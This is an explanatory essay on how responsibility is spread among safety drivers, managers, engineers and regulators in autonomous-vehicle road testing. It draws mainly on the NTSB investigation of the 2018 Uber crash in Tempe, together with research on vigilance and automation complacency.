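# Responsibility diffusion in autonomous vehicle testing: safety drivers, managers and engineers

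## Who does what in a road test, and what responsibility means

Companies that develop self-driving cars test them on public roads before the cars can drive safely on their own. In most of these tests, a safety driver sits behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when the system errs. Other people also affect the test's safety. Engineers write the software, supervisors oversee the drivers, managers decide how the programme runs, and government agencies set any rules that apply.

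Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person in a group to do less because each expects another to act. In road testing, it can leave a hazard unaddressed even though several people could have dealt with it. The best documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

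### Why unfinished systems go on the road

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task within set conditions. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) distinguishes it from driver assistance, such as lane-keeping, where a human remains the driver throughout. On the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, driver assistance covers Levels 0 to 2 and an ADS covers Levels 3 to 5. Uber was aiming for Level 4, at which a car needs no human help within its permitted conditions. In Tempe, the car was permitted to drive itself by day or night on streets Uber had already mapped, at speeds up to 45 mph, in any weather short of heavy rain or snow.

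Engineers build such a system by running it, finding where it fails and changing it. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background document to the investigation, gives the Tempe site's purpose as running the cars in autonomous mode and continually improving the software. Testers can stage some hazards on a track, where Uber's trainee drivers practised with motorised dummies in place of pedestrians. Drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the street.

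Finding faults and proving that a car is safe are different aims, though companies can pursue both on the same drive. According to the NTSB, Uber's safety drivers were supposed to demonstrate the technology's safety and reliability by operating the cars. In December 2018, the board told the US Department of Transportation that manufacturers' road tests of new technology cannot demonstrate safety, and that developers need to define system safety before they begin. Uber's internal audit after the crash similarly recommended that cars consistently pass a set of track tests before any road testing.

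A system under test will fail, so somebody has to catch the failures. Uber's ADS, for example, sounded an alert when it was about to leave its mapped area or when a sensor developed a fault, and the driver then took the wheel. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the car gave such an alert, and the driver had control three seconds later. But software can also misread a scene without registering an error, and then no alert sounds. Only a person who is already watching the road can catch that kind of failure. The safety driver is therefore a backstop, meant to act when all other protections have failed.

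### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's automated driving system (ADS) struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before impact. Streaming records show that a television show was playing on her account throughout the trip. The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path, and it was designed to rely on the driver to respond in an emergency. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency (too little checking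 of an automated system, usually because it seldom fails) as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### The parties and their powers

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had 254 safety drivers, 16 supervisors and 40 test cars in Tempe. The table, which draws on the two NTSB documents, shows what each party could do there at the time of the crash or shortly before it, and the limits of that power.

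| Party | What it controlled | Where its power stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver ("vehicle operator") | Could take over at any moment by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a knob | Did not set the software's rules or the staffing of the car |
| Second crew member | Watched the car's path, logged odd events, called out road signs, spoke to base | Sat in the passenger seat; Uber phased the position out in autumn 2017 |
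| Shift supervisor ("flight manager") | Debriefed drivers after each shift; could have reviewed video from the cabin | Saw a driver's conduct only after the drive, if at all |
| Head of operations | Ran operations and also held the duties of a safety manager | Had no background in safety management |
| Software engineers | Designed how the ADS detected objects, predicted paths and braked | Relied on the driver in emergencies beyond the system's braking limits |
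| Volvo, maker of the base vehicle | Built the car and its automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when a collision is imminent | Had enabled Uber to design the car so that AEB switched off under the ADS |
| State of Arizona | Licensed drivers, made traffic law, could suspend testing | Required no application for a test with a person aboard |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Set federal vehicle standards and acted on defects | Had no standard for an ADS; asked only for voluntary safety reports |

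On paper, the safety driver's role was the simplest. Uber required her to watch both the road and the automated driving system, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, report unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. The two NTSB documents differ on when she was to step in. The operations report describes a driver who takes over for any unsafe manoeuvre, such as running a red light or drifting out of lane. The NTSB's final report, describing the emergency design, says that Uber expected intervention only when a collision was truly imminent, not for a system error or a misclassified object. A driver following the second rule would wait longer to intervene.

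Practice can depart from either rule. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) summarises an interview study of 26 safety drivers by Chu and colleagues. The drivers steered or braked when they expected trouble, took over early and relied on each other's tips to cope with software they knew was defective. These habits probably make a given drive safer, but they may also hide faults from the engineers, who learn less about what the car would have done if the driver had waited.

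NHTSA oversees vehicles and the states oversee drivers, a division based on older cars, in which a human was clearly in control. In a test car, the NTSB observed, it may be unclear whether the computer or the human is in control, or whether they share it. According to Transport Topics, Jennifer Homendy, then a member of the NTSB, complained that the federal government had issued no safety standards and that some of the 29 states with rules had not issued robust ones.

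### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about such a crash often use one word for four things.

Being responsible can mean simply having caused something, by an act or an omission. The NTSB uses this sense when it names causes and states that it does not assign fault or blame. Its list can therefore include both Herzberg's own crossing and Uber's management failures. People still dispute which causes such lists should emphasise. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation, according to the trade magazine ISHN. In *Death By Uber 4*, a commentary on the investigation, Green finds it inexplicable that the board then made Vasquez the probable cause and everyone else a contributor.

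A duty exists before anything goes wrong. Uber's safety drivers, for example, had to keep their hands above the wheel, so a driver who folded her arms for an uneventful hour breached that duty even though she caused no harm.

Blame depends on what a person knew and could have done, as well as on whether they contributed to the harm. Suppose two safety drivers fail to see the same pedestrian, one while watching a television show and the other while entering a note on the company's tablet, as her job requires. Both lapses contribute to the collision, but most people would blame the second driver less, because her employer gave her a task that took her eyes off the road. Blame can also fall on someone who had little control over the system that failed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone".

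Legal liability concerns who must pay or face punishment under the law. Uber settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family shortly after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. A company can settle a claim without a court deciding who deserved blame.

In practice, people often have responsibility in one of these senses but not another. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that people who supervise partly automated cars carry legal and moral responsibility without the information, training and control they would need to bear it. Their subject is mainly private owners of Level 2 cars, so the argument applies only partly to Uber's drivers, whom the company paid to supervise the car and trained for at least three weeks. The concern about control remains, because training gave drivers no say in how the software braked.

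### The problem of many hands

Blame becomes the hardest of the four senses of responsibility to apply as the number of contributors grows. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that it is difficult to assign moral responsibility to any one official because many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state.

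Thompson rejected both the hierarchical view, which holds the person at the top responsible for everything, and the collective view, which holds the group responsible. He thought both distort the notion of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's conduct helped cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily. An engineer might deny having helped cause a collision by saying that it happened because the driver did not brake. A manager might admit having helped cause it but deny having done so voluntarily, pleading ignorance of what drivers did in the cars.

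Thompson (2014) returned to the subject in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* and suggested ways to assign responsibility to individuals. One is to describe the outcome narrowly. Investigators may not be able to single out anyone as the cause of a massive oil spill, but they may well find who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. Thompson also limited the plea of ignorance. An executive need not have foreseen one subordinate's particular lapse, but should anticipate common patterns of fault. Both points apply to Tempe. It is easier to answer who decided to put one person in the car instead of two than who killed Elaine Herzberg. And Uber had already caught other drivers using phones, so a manager could hardly call that kind of lapse unforeseeable.

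Even so, Thompson thought that the harm can still exceed the total blame after investigators have given every individual a fair share. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that claims of such a shortfall "in principle" are too quick and come mainly from a faulty method of analysis.

The Tempe record does not settle the choice between them, partly because it rarely identifies individuals. For instance, the NTSB describes the removal of the second crew member as an operational decision by the Advanced Technologies Group but does not say which manager made it. Thompson criticised the 9/11 Commission for a similar reluctance to name individuals, arguing that nobody can tell which post to redesign without knowing who made or failed to make a decision. The two investigations had different mandates, and the NTSB's rules keep it from assigning fault, but its omission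 leaves much the same practical problem.

### Three failures that look alike

The problem of many hands arises when people look back at an outcome and try to decide who was responsible. Why nobody acted beforehand is a separate question, and commentators tend to confuse three different failures when they answer it.

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several people could act but each holds back, expecting another to do so. In a road test, an engineer might leave a known software weakness unfixed for another month because a driver is watching. The driver might glance away because the car has handled the street dozens of times. A manager might see a driver and a working car and check no further. Psychologists have tested the effect in experiments where people share a monitoring task.

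An unassigned duty is a safety task that no one has been given, even if people believe otherwise. One example is the review of Uber's test plan by a public authority. Arizona did not ask for an application when a person was aboard, and NHTSA neither required safety reports nor evaluated the ones it received. Even a diligent official in either place might never have seen the plan.

The third failure is giving a duty to someone who cannot perform it. Uber's head of operations held a safety manager's duties without experience in safety management. The safety driver is a more contested example. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash, so a person could have prevented it. But the board also concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring an automated system for failures. If so, the driver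 could not do the job because it required staying attentive for hours.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Naming a responsible person solves the problem of an unassigned duty, but it doesn't help a driver whose task demands more than people can sustain. That driver needs a different task or technical help. A second watcher may help an overloaded driver, but also gives that driver someone else to rely on.

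Investigators can detect the second and third failures fairly well from records. Organisation charts, job descriptions and permit rules show whether anyone held a duty, while training files, staffing levels and work schedules show whether that person had the means to perform it. Diffusion is harder to establish because it concerns what people believed about one another. Investigators mostly learn this by asking, and answers given after a death are weak evidence. Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been attending to the company's tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Investigators could check her account against a log and a cabin camera. For the engineers and managers, the record shows that Uber's emergency design assumed an attentive driver, but it does not show whether anyone tested the software less carefully because of that assumption.

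## Why people stop watching a machine that rarely fails

A safety driver spends most of a shift watching a car that drives well, waiting for an error that may not come that day. Psychologists have studied this kind of waiting since the Second World War, and they distinguish two problems with it. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch. It can begin within minutes. The second is automation complacency, which depends on trust. That trust can build over weeks of uneventful driving, so a complacent driver may be inattentive from the first minute of a shift.

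### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating this decline for the Royal Air Force in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the field. He published the results in 1948 as *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*.

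In the Mackworth clock test, participants watched a dial whose pointer moved in regular steps. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a button when they noticed. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about 12 double jumps per half-hour, in watches that usually lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on tank crews. In later experiments by other researchers, the decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement*, which covers 75 years of this research, cites an experiment in which people also took longer to respond over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes.

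Rest helps. When Mackworth gave participants a 30-minute break after their first half-hour, they recovered fully. Shorter watches and feedback on performance helped too.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a road test. Mackworth's participants had a signal every two or three minutes, whereas a test car may go for days without a dangerous error. Signals are harder to catch when they are rarer, and when they could appear anywhere at any moment, as a software error can. The effect of a complicated scene is less clear. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Jerison in which people watched three displays at once and lost accuracy from the first signal onward. But Adams and his colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, although the participants missed signals throughout. A busy street may therefore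 hold a driver's attention more steadily than a clock would, but the driver may still miss some errors.

A person can also see a signal and not respond to it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such tasks, separates how well people tell signals from non-signals and how much evidence they want before they respond. The measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real signals that a person reports, F is the share of non-signals that the person reports by mistake, and z converts each share into a distance on the normal curve.

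Ana and Ben are two invented safety drivers. Ana takes over in 84 percent of cases where the car is making a dangerous error and in 16 percent of cases where it only appears to be making one. Ben takes over in 50 percent of the real errors and 2 percent of the apparent ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, which means they can tell real errors from apparent ones equally well, but Ben waits for more evidence and so doesn't take over in half of the dangerous cases.

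Many experiments have found that the vigilance decrement, the drop in detections during a long watch, often happens because people learn how rare signals are and become more reluctant to report one. Their ability to distinguish signals from noise holds up except in very demanding tasks. If safety drivers change in the same way, their instructions matter as well as their rest. Uber expected drivers to wait for a truly imminent collision, which amounted to an instruction to be reluctant to intervene.

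### Trust in a steady system

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the standard experiment on complacency. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept a target aligned and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked the simulated aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others.

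After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The people with the variable routine kept checking it. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

That last result complicates the argument that safety drivers become complacent, because a person whose only job is to watch more closely resembles the participants who did well. But it may not apply to safety drivers, since the sessions were short and the routine failed far more often than a test car that is nearly ready for the public. In later flight-simulation experiments, where reliability was closer to that of real equipment, people's monitoring suffered severely and got worse as they gained experience with the system.

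Uber's lone drivers had to record events on a tablet as well as watch the road, which meant looking away from time to time. A personal phone adds a task that the employer never planned for, and a driver who trusts the car has more attention to give to the phone.

The NTSB relied on this research in its Tempe analysis, citing evidence of complacency in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship. It had also named overreliance on automation in the probable causes of two car crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. The drivers in those crashes were using Level 2 assistance in cars sold to the public, so they had no safety driver training.

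### The task that automation leaves behind

Ten years before the complacency experiment, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the trouble begins with how engineers divide the work between people and machines. Writing about chemical plants and flight decks, she observed that designers regard people as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them.

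The operator of an automated system usually still has to monitor it and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge thought automation undermined both tasks, and she called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". She took from Mackworth's work that nobody can keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Manual skills also deteriorate without use, and an emergency calls for more skill than normal running does. Operators need a current picture of what the process is doing, too. In plants with manual control, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Someone monitoring automation who has to act within seconds has no such picture.

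Bainbridge also considered the usual remedies. Employers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can signal a problem, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. If the computer were made to fail more often, operators would stay alert but stop trusting it. She wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways. Where a failure develops within a few seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

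Her argument fits Tempe closely in some respects. The ADS's failure was not obvious, because it reported no sensor or system fault during the trip, even as it repeatedly reclassified Herzberg. Uber's tablet was a weaker aid than a log, because drivers made entries only for unusual events. The screen required no input from the driver for the last 19 minutes of the drive.

In other respects, Bainbridge overstated the problem or described one that differs from the safety driver's. Mackworth's participants lost about a tenth of their accuracy in the first half-hour, but they could still watch. A safety driver can keep up ordinary driving skills on the way to work, while a plant operator may go months without touching the controls. In a car, losing track of the surrounding traffic matters more than losing skill, and it can happen when a driver looks down for a few seconds.

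### Looking at a hazard without reacting

People can look at a hazard and still fail to respond, so a company cannot solve inattention just by keeping drivers' eyes on the road. Victor and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, using test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Participants supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The lead vehicle then pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid.

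Reminders kept the drivers' eyes forward and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking at it. Some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own duty to supervise it. They saw the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it. This is close to Ben's problem but more dangerous, because a driver who waits for the car to brake may then brake too late.

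Most recent experiments have concentrated on gaze and fatigue. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), Cai, Demir and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 licensed drivers in a simulator built around a real Peugeot. The participants had no phone or game and had to be ready to take over. While driving manually, they looked consistently at the road. Under automation, they looked for long periods at a tablet that displayed the speed limit, upcoming events and how well the car perceived its surroundings. A screen meant to keep people informed can therefore draw their eyes away from the road. Cai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and others, in which drivers directed 41.2 percent of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75.4 percent during manual driving.

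People can become tired from too little stimulation, which researchers call passive fatigue. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) used recordings of brain activity on a test track and found both fatigue and mental underload more pronounced at Level 3, where the car drives but may ask the person to take over. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) studied conversation with a chatbot as a remedy for passive fatigue. To induce the fatigue, participants rode repeated, uneventful laps of a track before a takeover request on the final lap. Uber's drivers in Tempe also repeated a loop, which was 11.2 miles long and had real traffic.

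Nearly all of these participants were ordinary drivers, and there is less research on professional safety drivers. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) draws on earlier studies to name passive fatigue, distraction, over-reliance on automation and prolonged driving as the main causes of poor alertness. It also presents a system that detects inattention but not drowsiness. The safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed in 2023 described a different experience, in which they made a habit of taking over early. Interviews cannot measure how often those drivers missed something, but their accounts suggest that frequent, familiar software faults give drivers a reason to stay alert, which they may lose as the software improves.

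### The driver's attention in Tempe

After the Tempe crash, NTSB investigators used cabin video to analyse where the safety driver looked during the almost 39 minutes that the car spent on public roads. The car was moving for 31.5 of those minutes, and she spent 34 percent of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

The safety driver's longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. It came on the first loop, about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of North Mill Avenue, and the car came through safely. In the nearly three minutes before the collision, she looked down 23 times, or about once every eight seconds. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds, while the car travelled more than 300 feet.

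By these figures, the driver kept checking the road but left gaps between checks. A three-second glance away could use up most of the two to four seconds available for responding to Herzberg, and the driver had already taken several such glances in the preceding minutes without consequence.

The vigilance decrement explains little of the safety driver's inattention, because her attention was divided from the start and did not simply fade over the trip. She placed her phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive started, and a television show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., shortly before the car reached a public road. Investigators also ruled out fatigue as a factor.

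Complacency fits the timing better. The safety driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, covering more than 800 miles, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The surrounding stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in ten years. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car. A driver who knew this history could reasonably have concluded that other motorists were the main danger.

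The NTSB concluded that the driver's prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". It inferred this from her behaviour, since a camera records where a driver looks but not how much she trusts the car. A bored driver with little faith in the software could have looked away just as often. Whether streaming a show should count as complacency or misconduct matters mainly for assigning blame. Supervisors could have seen the pattern earlier, but they rarely reviewed the cabin videos.

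### Google, Waymo and Avride

In 2012, Google let employees from outside its self-driving project use the cars on motorways. It told them to pay attention at all times and warned them that cameras would record them. One employee still turned round at 65 mph to look for a phone charger on the back seat, according to the company's 2015 account of the trial. Google decided to pursue cars that would never need a person to take over. The employees were volunteers who used the cars for their own journeys, so their behaviour is better evidence about future customers than about paid safety drivers. But knowing that they were being recorded did not keep all of them watching the road.

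In June 2018, a paid safety driver for Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, fell asleep while working alone near Mountain View, California, according to the technology news outlet The Information. He had been on the road for about an hour. He apparently touched the accelerator, which switched off the self-driving software, and did not respond to the car's alerts. The car then hit the median. If the report is right, the crash was caused by the sleeping driver rather than by a driving error in the software, which had been working until he switched it off.

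Both accounts come from individual episodes that someone chose to report, and neither shows how often drivers in these programmes stopped paying attention. A count of crashes cannot show whether a person had stopped watching or saw the danger but had no time to act. The first would be evidence of complacency, while the second would point to a task that nobody could perform. In 2026, NHTSA was investigating Avride, which supplies self-driving cars to Uber, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. OECD's *NHTSA Investigates Avride-Uber Robotaxi Crashes in Texas*, an AI-generated summary, links the crashes to failures in Avride's driving system and mentions property damage and one minor injury, but does not describe what anyone on board did.

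### When better software makes a test more dangerous

Drivers' attention matters for safety only in combination with the software's errors. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the person and the car as one system and multiply two quantities:

unprevented failures per mile = failures of the ADS per mile × chance that the driver does not deal with a failure

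Koopman and Osyk argue that as a vehicle's errors become rarer, its safety driver becomes less likely to respond to each one correctly and in time, and that this relationship is not linear. If they are right, testing does not become safer in proportion to improvements in the software.

The table shows how this can work. All of its numbers are invented.

| Stage of development | The ADS fails once every | The driver misses | Result: one unprevented failure every |
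|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 miles | 1 failure in 10,000 | 100,000 miles |
| Middle | 1,000 miles | 1 failure in 50 | 50,000 miles |
| Late | 100,000 miles | 1 failure in 5 | 500,000 miles |

Between the early and middle stages, the software becomes 100 times more reliable, but the driver becomes 200 times more likely to miss a failure, so unprevented failures happen twice as often. To keep the test as safe as before, the driver would have to miss no more than 1 failure in 100. By the late stage, the driver misses 1 failure in 5, but failures are so rare that the test is safer than in the early stage.

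In a 100-mile shift, the early car fails about ten times, so its driver can easily see that it is unfinished. The middle-stage car fails about once in ten shifts, so its driver may go two working weeks without a problem and then have a few seconds to respond to one. Koopman and Osyk's argument implies that this middle stage can be the most dangerous, because the car still fails often enough to hurt people but too rarely to hold the driver's attention.

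The multiplication is hard to dispute if both figures refer to the same kind of failure. Hesitating at a junction and failing to brake for a pedestrian should not go into one average, because drivers may catch nearly all of the hesitations and far fewer of the braking failures. The vigilance and complacency experiments support the claim that drivers get worse at catching failures as failures grow rare. The danger of the middle stage depends on how steeply drivers get worse on real roads, which is unknown. If the driver in the example missed only 1 failure in 500 at that stage, unprevented failures would fall to one every 500,000 miles, and the better software would make the test safer.

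A company would struggle to measure this for its own fleet. It can count takeovers, but a missed failure that harms nobody may leave no obvious trace. Misses that come to light are also rare. At the invented middle-stage rates, a fleet would need to drive about 500,000 miles to accumulate ten, and by then the software would probably have changed. Takeover counts can also mislead, because they fall both when the software improves and when drivers stop noticing its errors.

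The relation also leaves out hazards the driver creates, such as falling asleep with a foot on the accelerator. These can occur even when the ADS is working correctly, so a company has to add them to the total.

Koopman and Osyk's reasoning implies that during the middle stage, drivers need closer support as the car improves, until the software is close to safe without them. Bainbridge similarly thought that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, might need the greatest investment in training. Managers, however, are naturally inclined to relax supervision after a good run, since the car seems to need less of it.

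## How reliance on the driver lowered the standard set for the machine

Engineers can rely too heavily on a safety driver, just as a driver can rely too heavily on the car. If they expect the driver to catch an error, they have less reason to prevent it. Uber built this expectation into its ADS. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a background document for the Tempe investigation, describes the driver as the "primary countermeasure" in emergencies that needed harder braking than Uber allowed the ADS to apply.

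### The last six seconds

The Tempe car carried radars, cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The ADS used their data to classify each object near the road as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and to predict where it would go. If that path crossed the car's own, the ADS changed the car's speed or course. The table shows how the ADS responded to Elaine Herzberg, according to data the NTSB obtained from Uber.

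| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
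| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Safety driver turns the wheel, which switches off the ADS |

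The ADS predicted an object's path from its past positions, called its tracking history, and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, had the goal of travelling along that lane. Whenever the ADS changed Herzberg's class, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. A single sighting doesn't show direction of travel, so after most changes the ADS predicted that she would stay where she was.

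When the ADS briefly kept the same classification for the pedestrian, it could use her tracking history again, but the goal it assigned to that class distorted the prediction. At 3.9 seconds and again at 2.5 seconds before impact, the ADS predicted that she would travel up the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would, when she was walking across it.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to pass Herzberg on the right. She was walking from the car's left to its right, so the plan would have steered the car in the direction she was heading. Within 0.3 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the ADS registered an emergency.

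The car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph over these seconds, mainly because it was preparing for a right turn at the next junction. Investigators could not tell whether the slowdown planned at 0.2 seconds had started before the driver took the wheel.

Fortune (2018), covering the NTSB's preliminary report that May, gave a slightly different account. It reported that the ADS recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, and quoted the board's statement that the system "is not designed to alert the operator". The final report includes an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but the car was then only about 12 feet from Herzberg, too close for any driver to respond.

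### Jaywalkers in the training but not in the software

Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from a person's movement that they would cross midblock, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

The NTSB said the automated driving system (ADS) failed to recognise her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and its design did not consider jaywalkers. This explanation is incomplete. By the board's own account, the ADS classified an object before assigning it a goal, so a missing goal does not explain the failure. The bicycle she was pushing may have contributed, since the ADS twice classified her as a bicycle.

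Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers, so the company knew about the hazard. The board's report describes drivers' encounters with jaywalkers as routine in one passage and occasional in another.

The layout of the crash site was a further warning that people might cross there. The median of North Mill Avenue had an X-shaped area of brick paving that looked like a footpath, alongside four signs telling people not to cross. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists there in one day, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that were hard to walk on.

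Uber may have deliberately left jaywalkers to the driver until the software could handle them. That would be defensible if the company told drivers which hazards they alone had to handle. Training did cover the system's limitations, but the NTSB does not specify whether it covered this one. A driver who had often watched the car respond to people on crosswalks might reasonably expect it to respond to someone a few hundred feet further on. In the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, some drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still relied on the car to deal with it.

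It is also possible that nobody compared the training course with the software's design. The NTSB does not record Uber's reasons for leaving out a goal for midblock crossings or discarding tracking history. Either could be a gap in an unfinished product. The evidence that Uber relied on the driver is much stronger for the emergency braking rules, because the company cited that reliance when it explained the rules to investigators.

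### A second without braking

Uber's engineers limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or about 0.71 g, and allowed deceleration to rise by no more than 5 m/s² each second. At that rate the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum. In Tempe, the ADS recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber defined an emergency as any situation in which preventing a collision would require exceeding either limit. In an emergency, the ADS began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not warn the driver that this second had begun.

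If the danger remained after one second, the ADS braked as hard as its braking limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the collision less severe.

Taken literally, these rules let the ADS brake hard after the one-second pause only if the danger had eased in the meantime, for instance because a pedestrian had turned back. The ADS registered an emergency only when preventing a collision required more braking than the limits allowed. A second later, a car at Tempe speeds would be about 60 feet closer, and avoiding a stationary obstacle would require even harder braking. If nothing changed, the car would therefore slow only gradually, even for a real obstacle.

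Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because it was worried about false alarms, in which the ADS detected a hazard that did not exist and made an extreme manoeuvre. The NTSB gives no separate reason why the system did not alert the driver during that second, or why it was designed not to brake when braking could only make a crash less severe. Frequent false alarms might explain the lack of an alert, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. But without an alert, a distracted driver had no prompt to look up.

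Uber expected the driver to recognise the danger and take control during the second in which the car held back its brakes. But a driver who followed Uber's rule of intervening only when a collision was truly imminent might spend that second waiting to see whether the car would brake.

### The brakes that Volvo had fitted

The Volvo XC90 came with City Safety, which included automatic emergency braking (AEB) and warned the driver before it braked. It could brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and cut the car's speed by up to 28 mph. Engaging Uber's automated driving system (ADS) switched City Safety off.

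Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons for switching off the car's automatic emergency braking (AEB). Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so either system might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent braking commands at once. No federal standard required AEB, so switching it off did not break any vehicle rule.

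According to the preliminary report, as quoted by Fortune, Uber's purpose was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The two explanations are compatible, because conflicting brake commands could make a car behave erratically.

Matousek and Bort, citing employees and internal documents, reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April. Business Insider also reported that insiders blamed chaos inside the organisation. The NTSB made no finding of this kind. Worry about false alarms and the wish for a smooth demonstration would have led to the same design, so we cannot tell from the software alone which mattered more.

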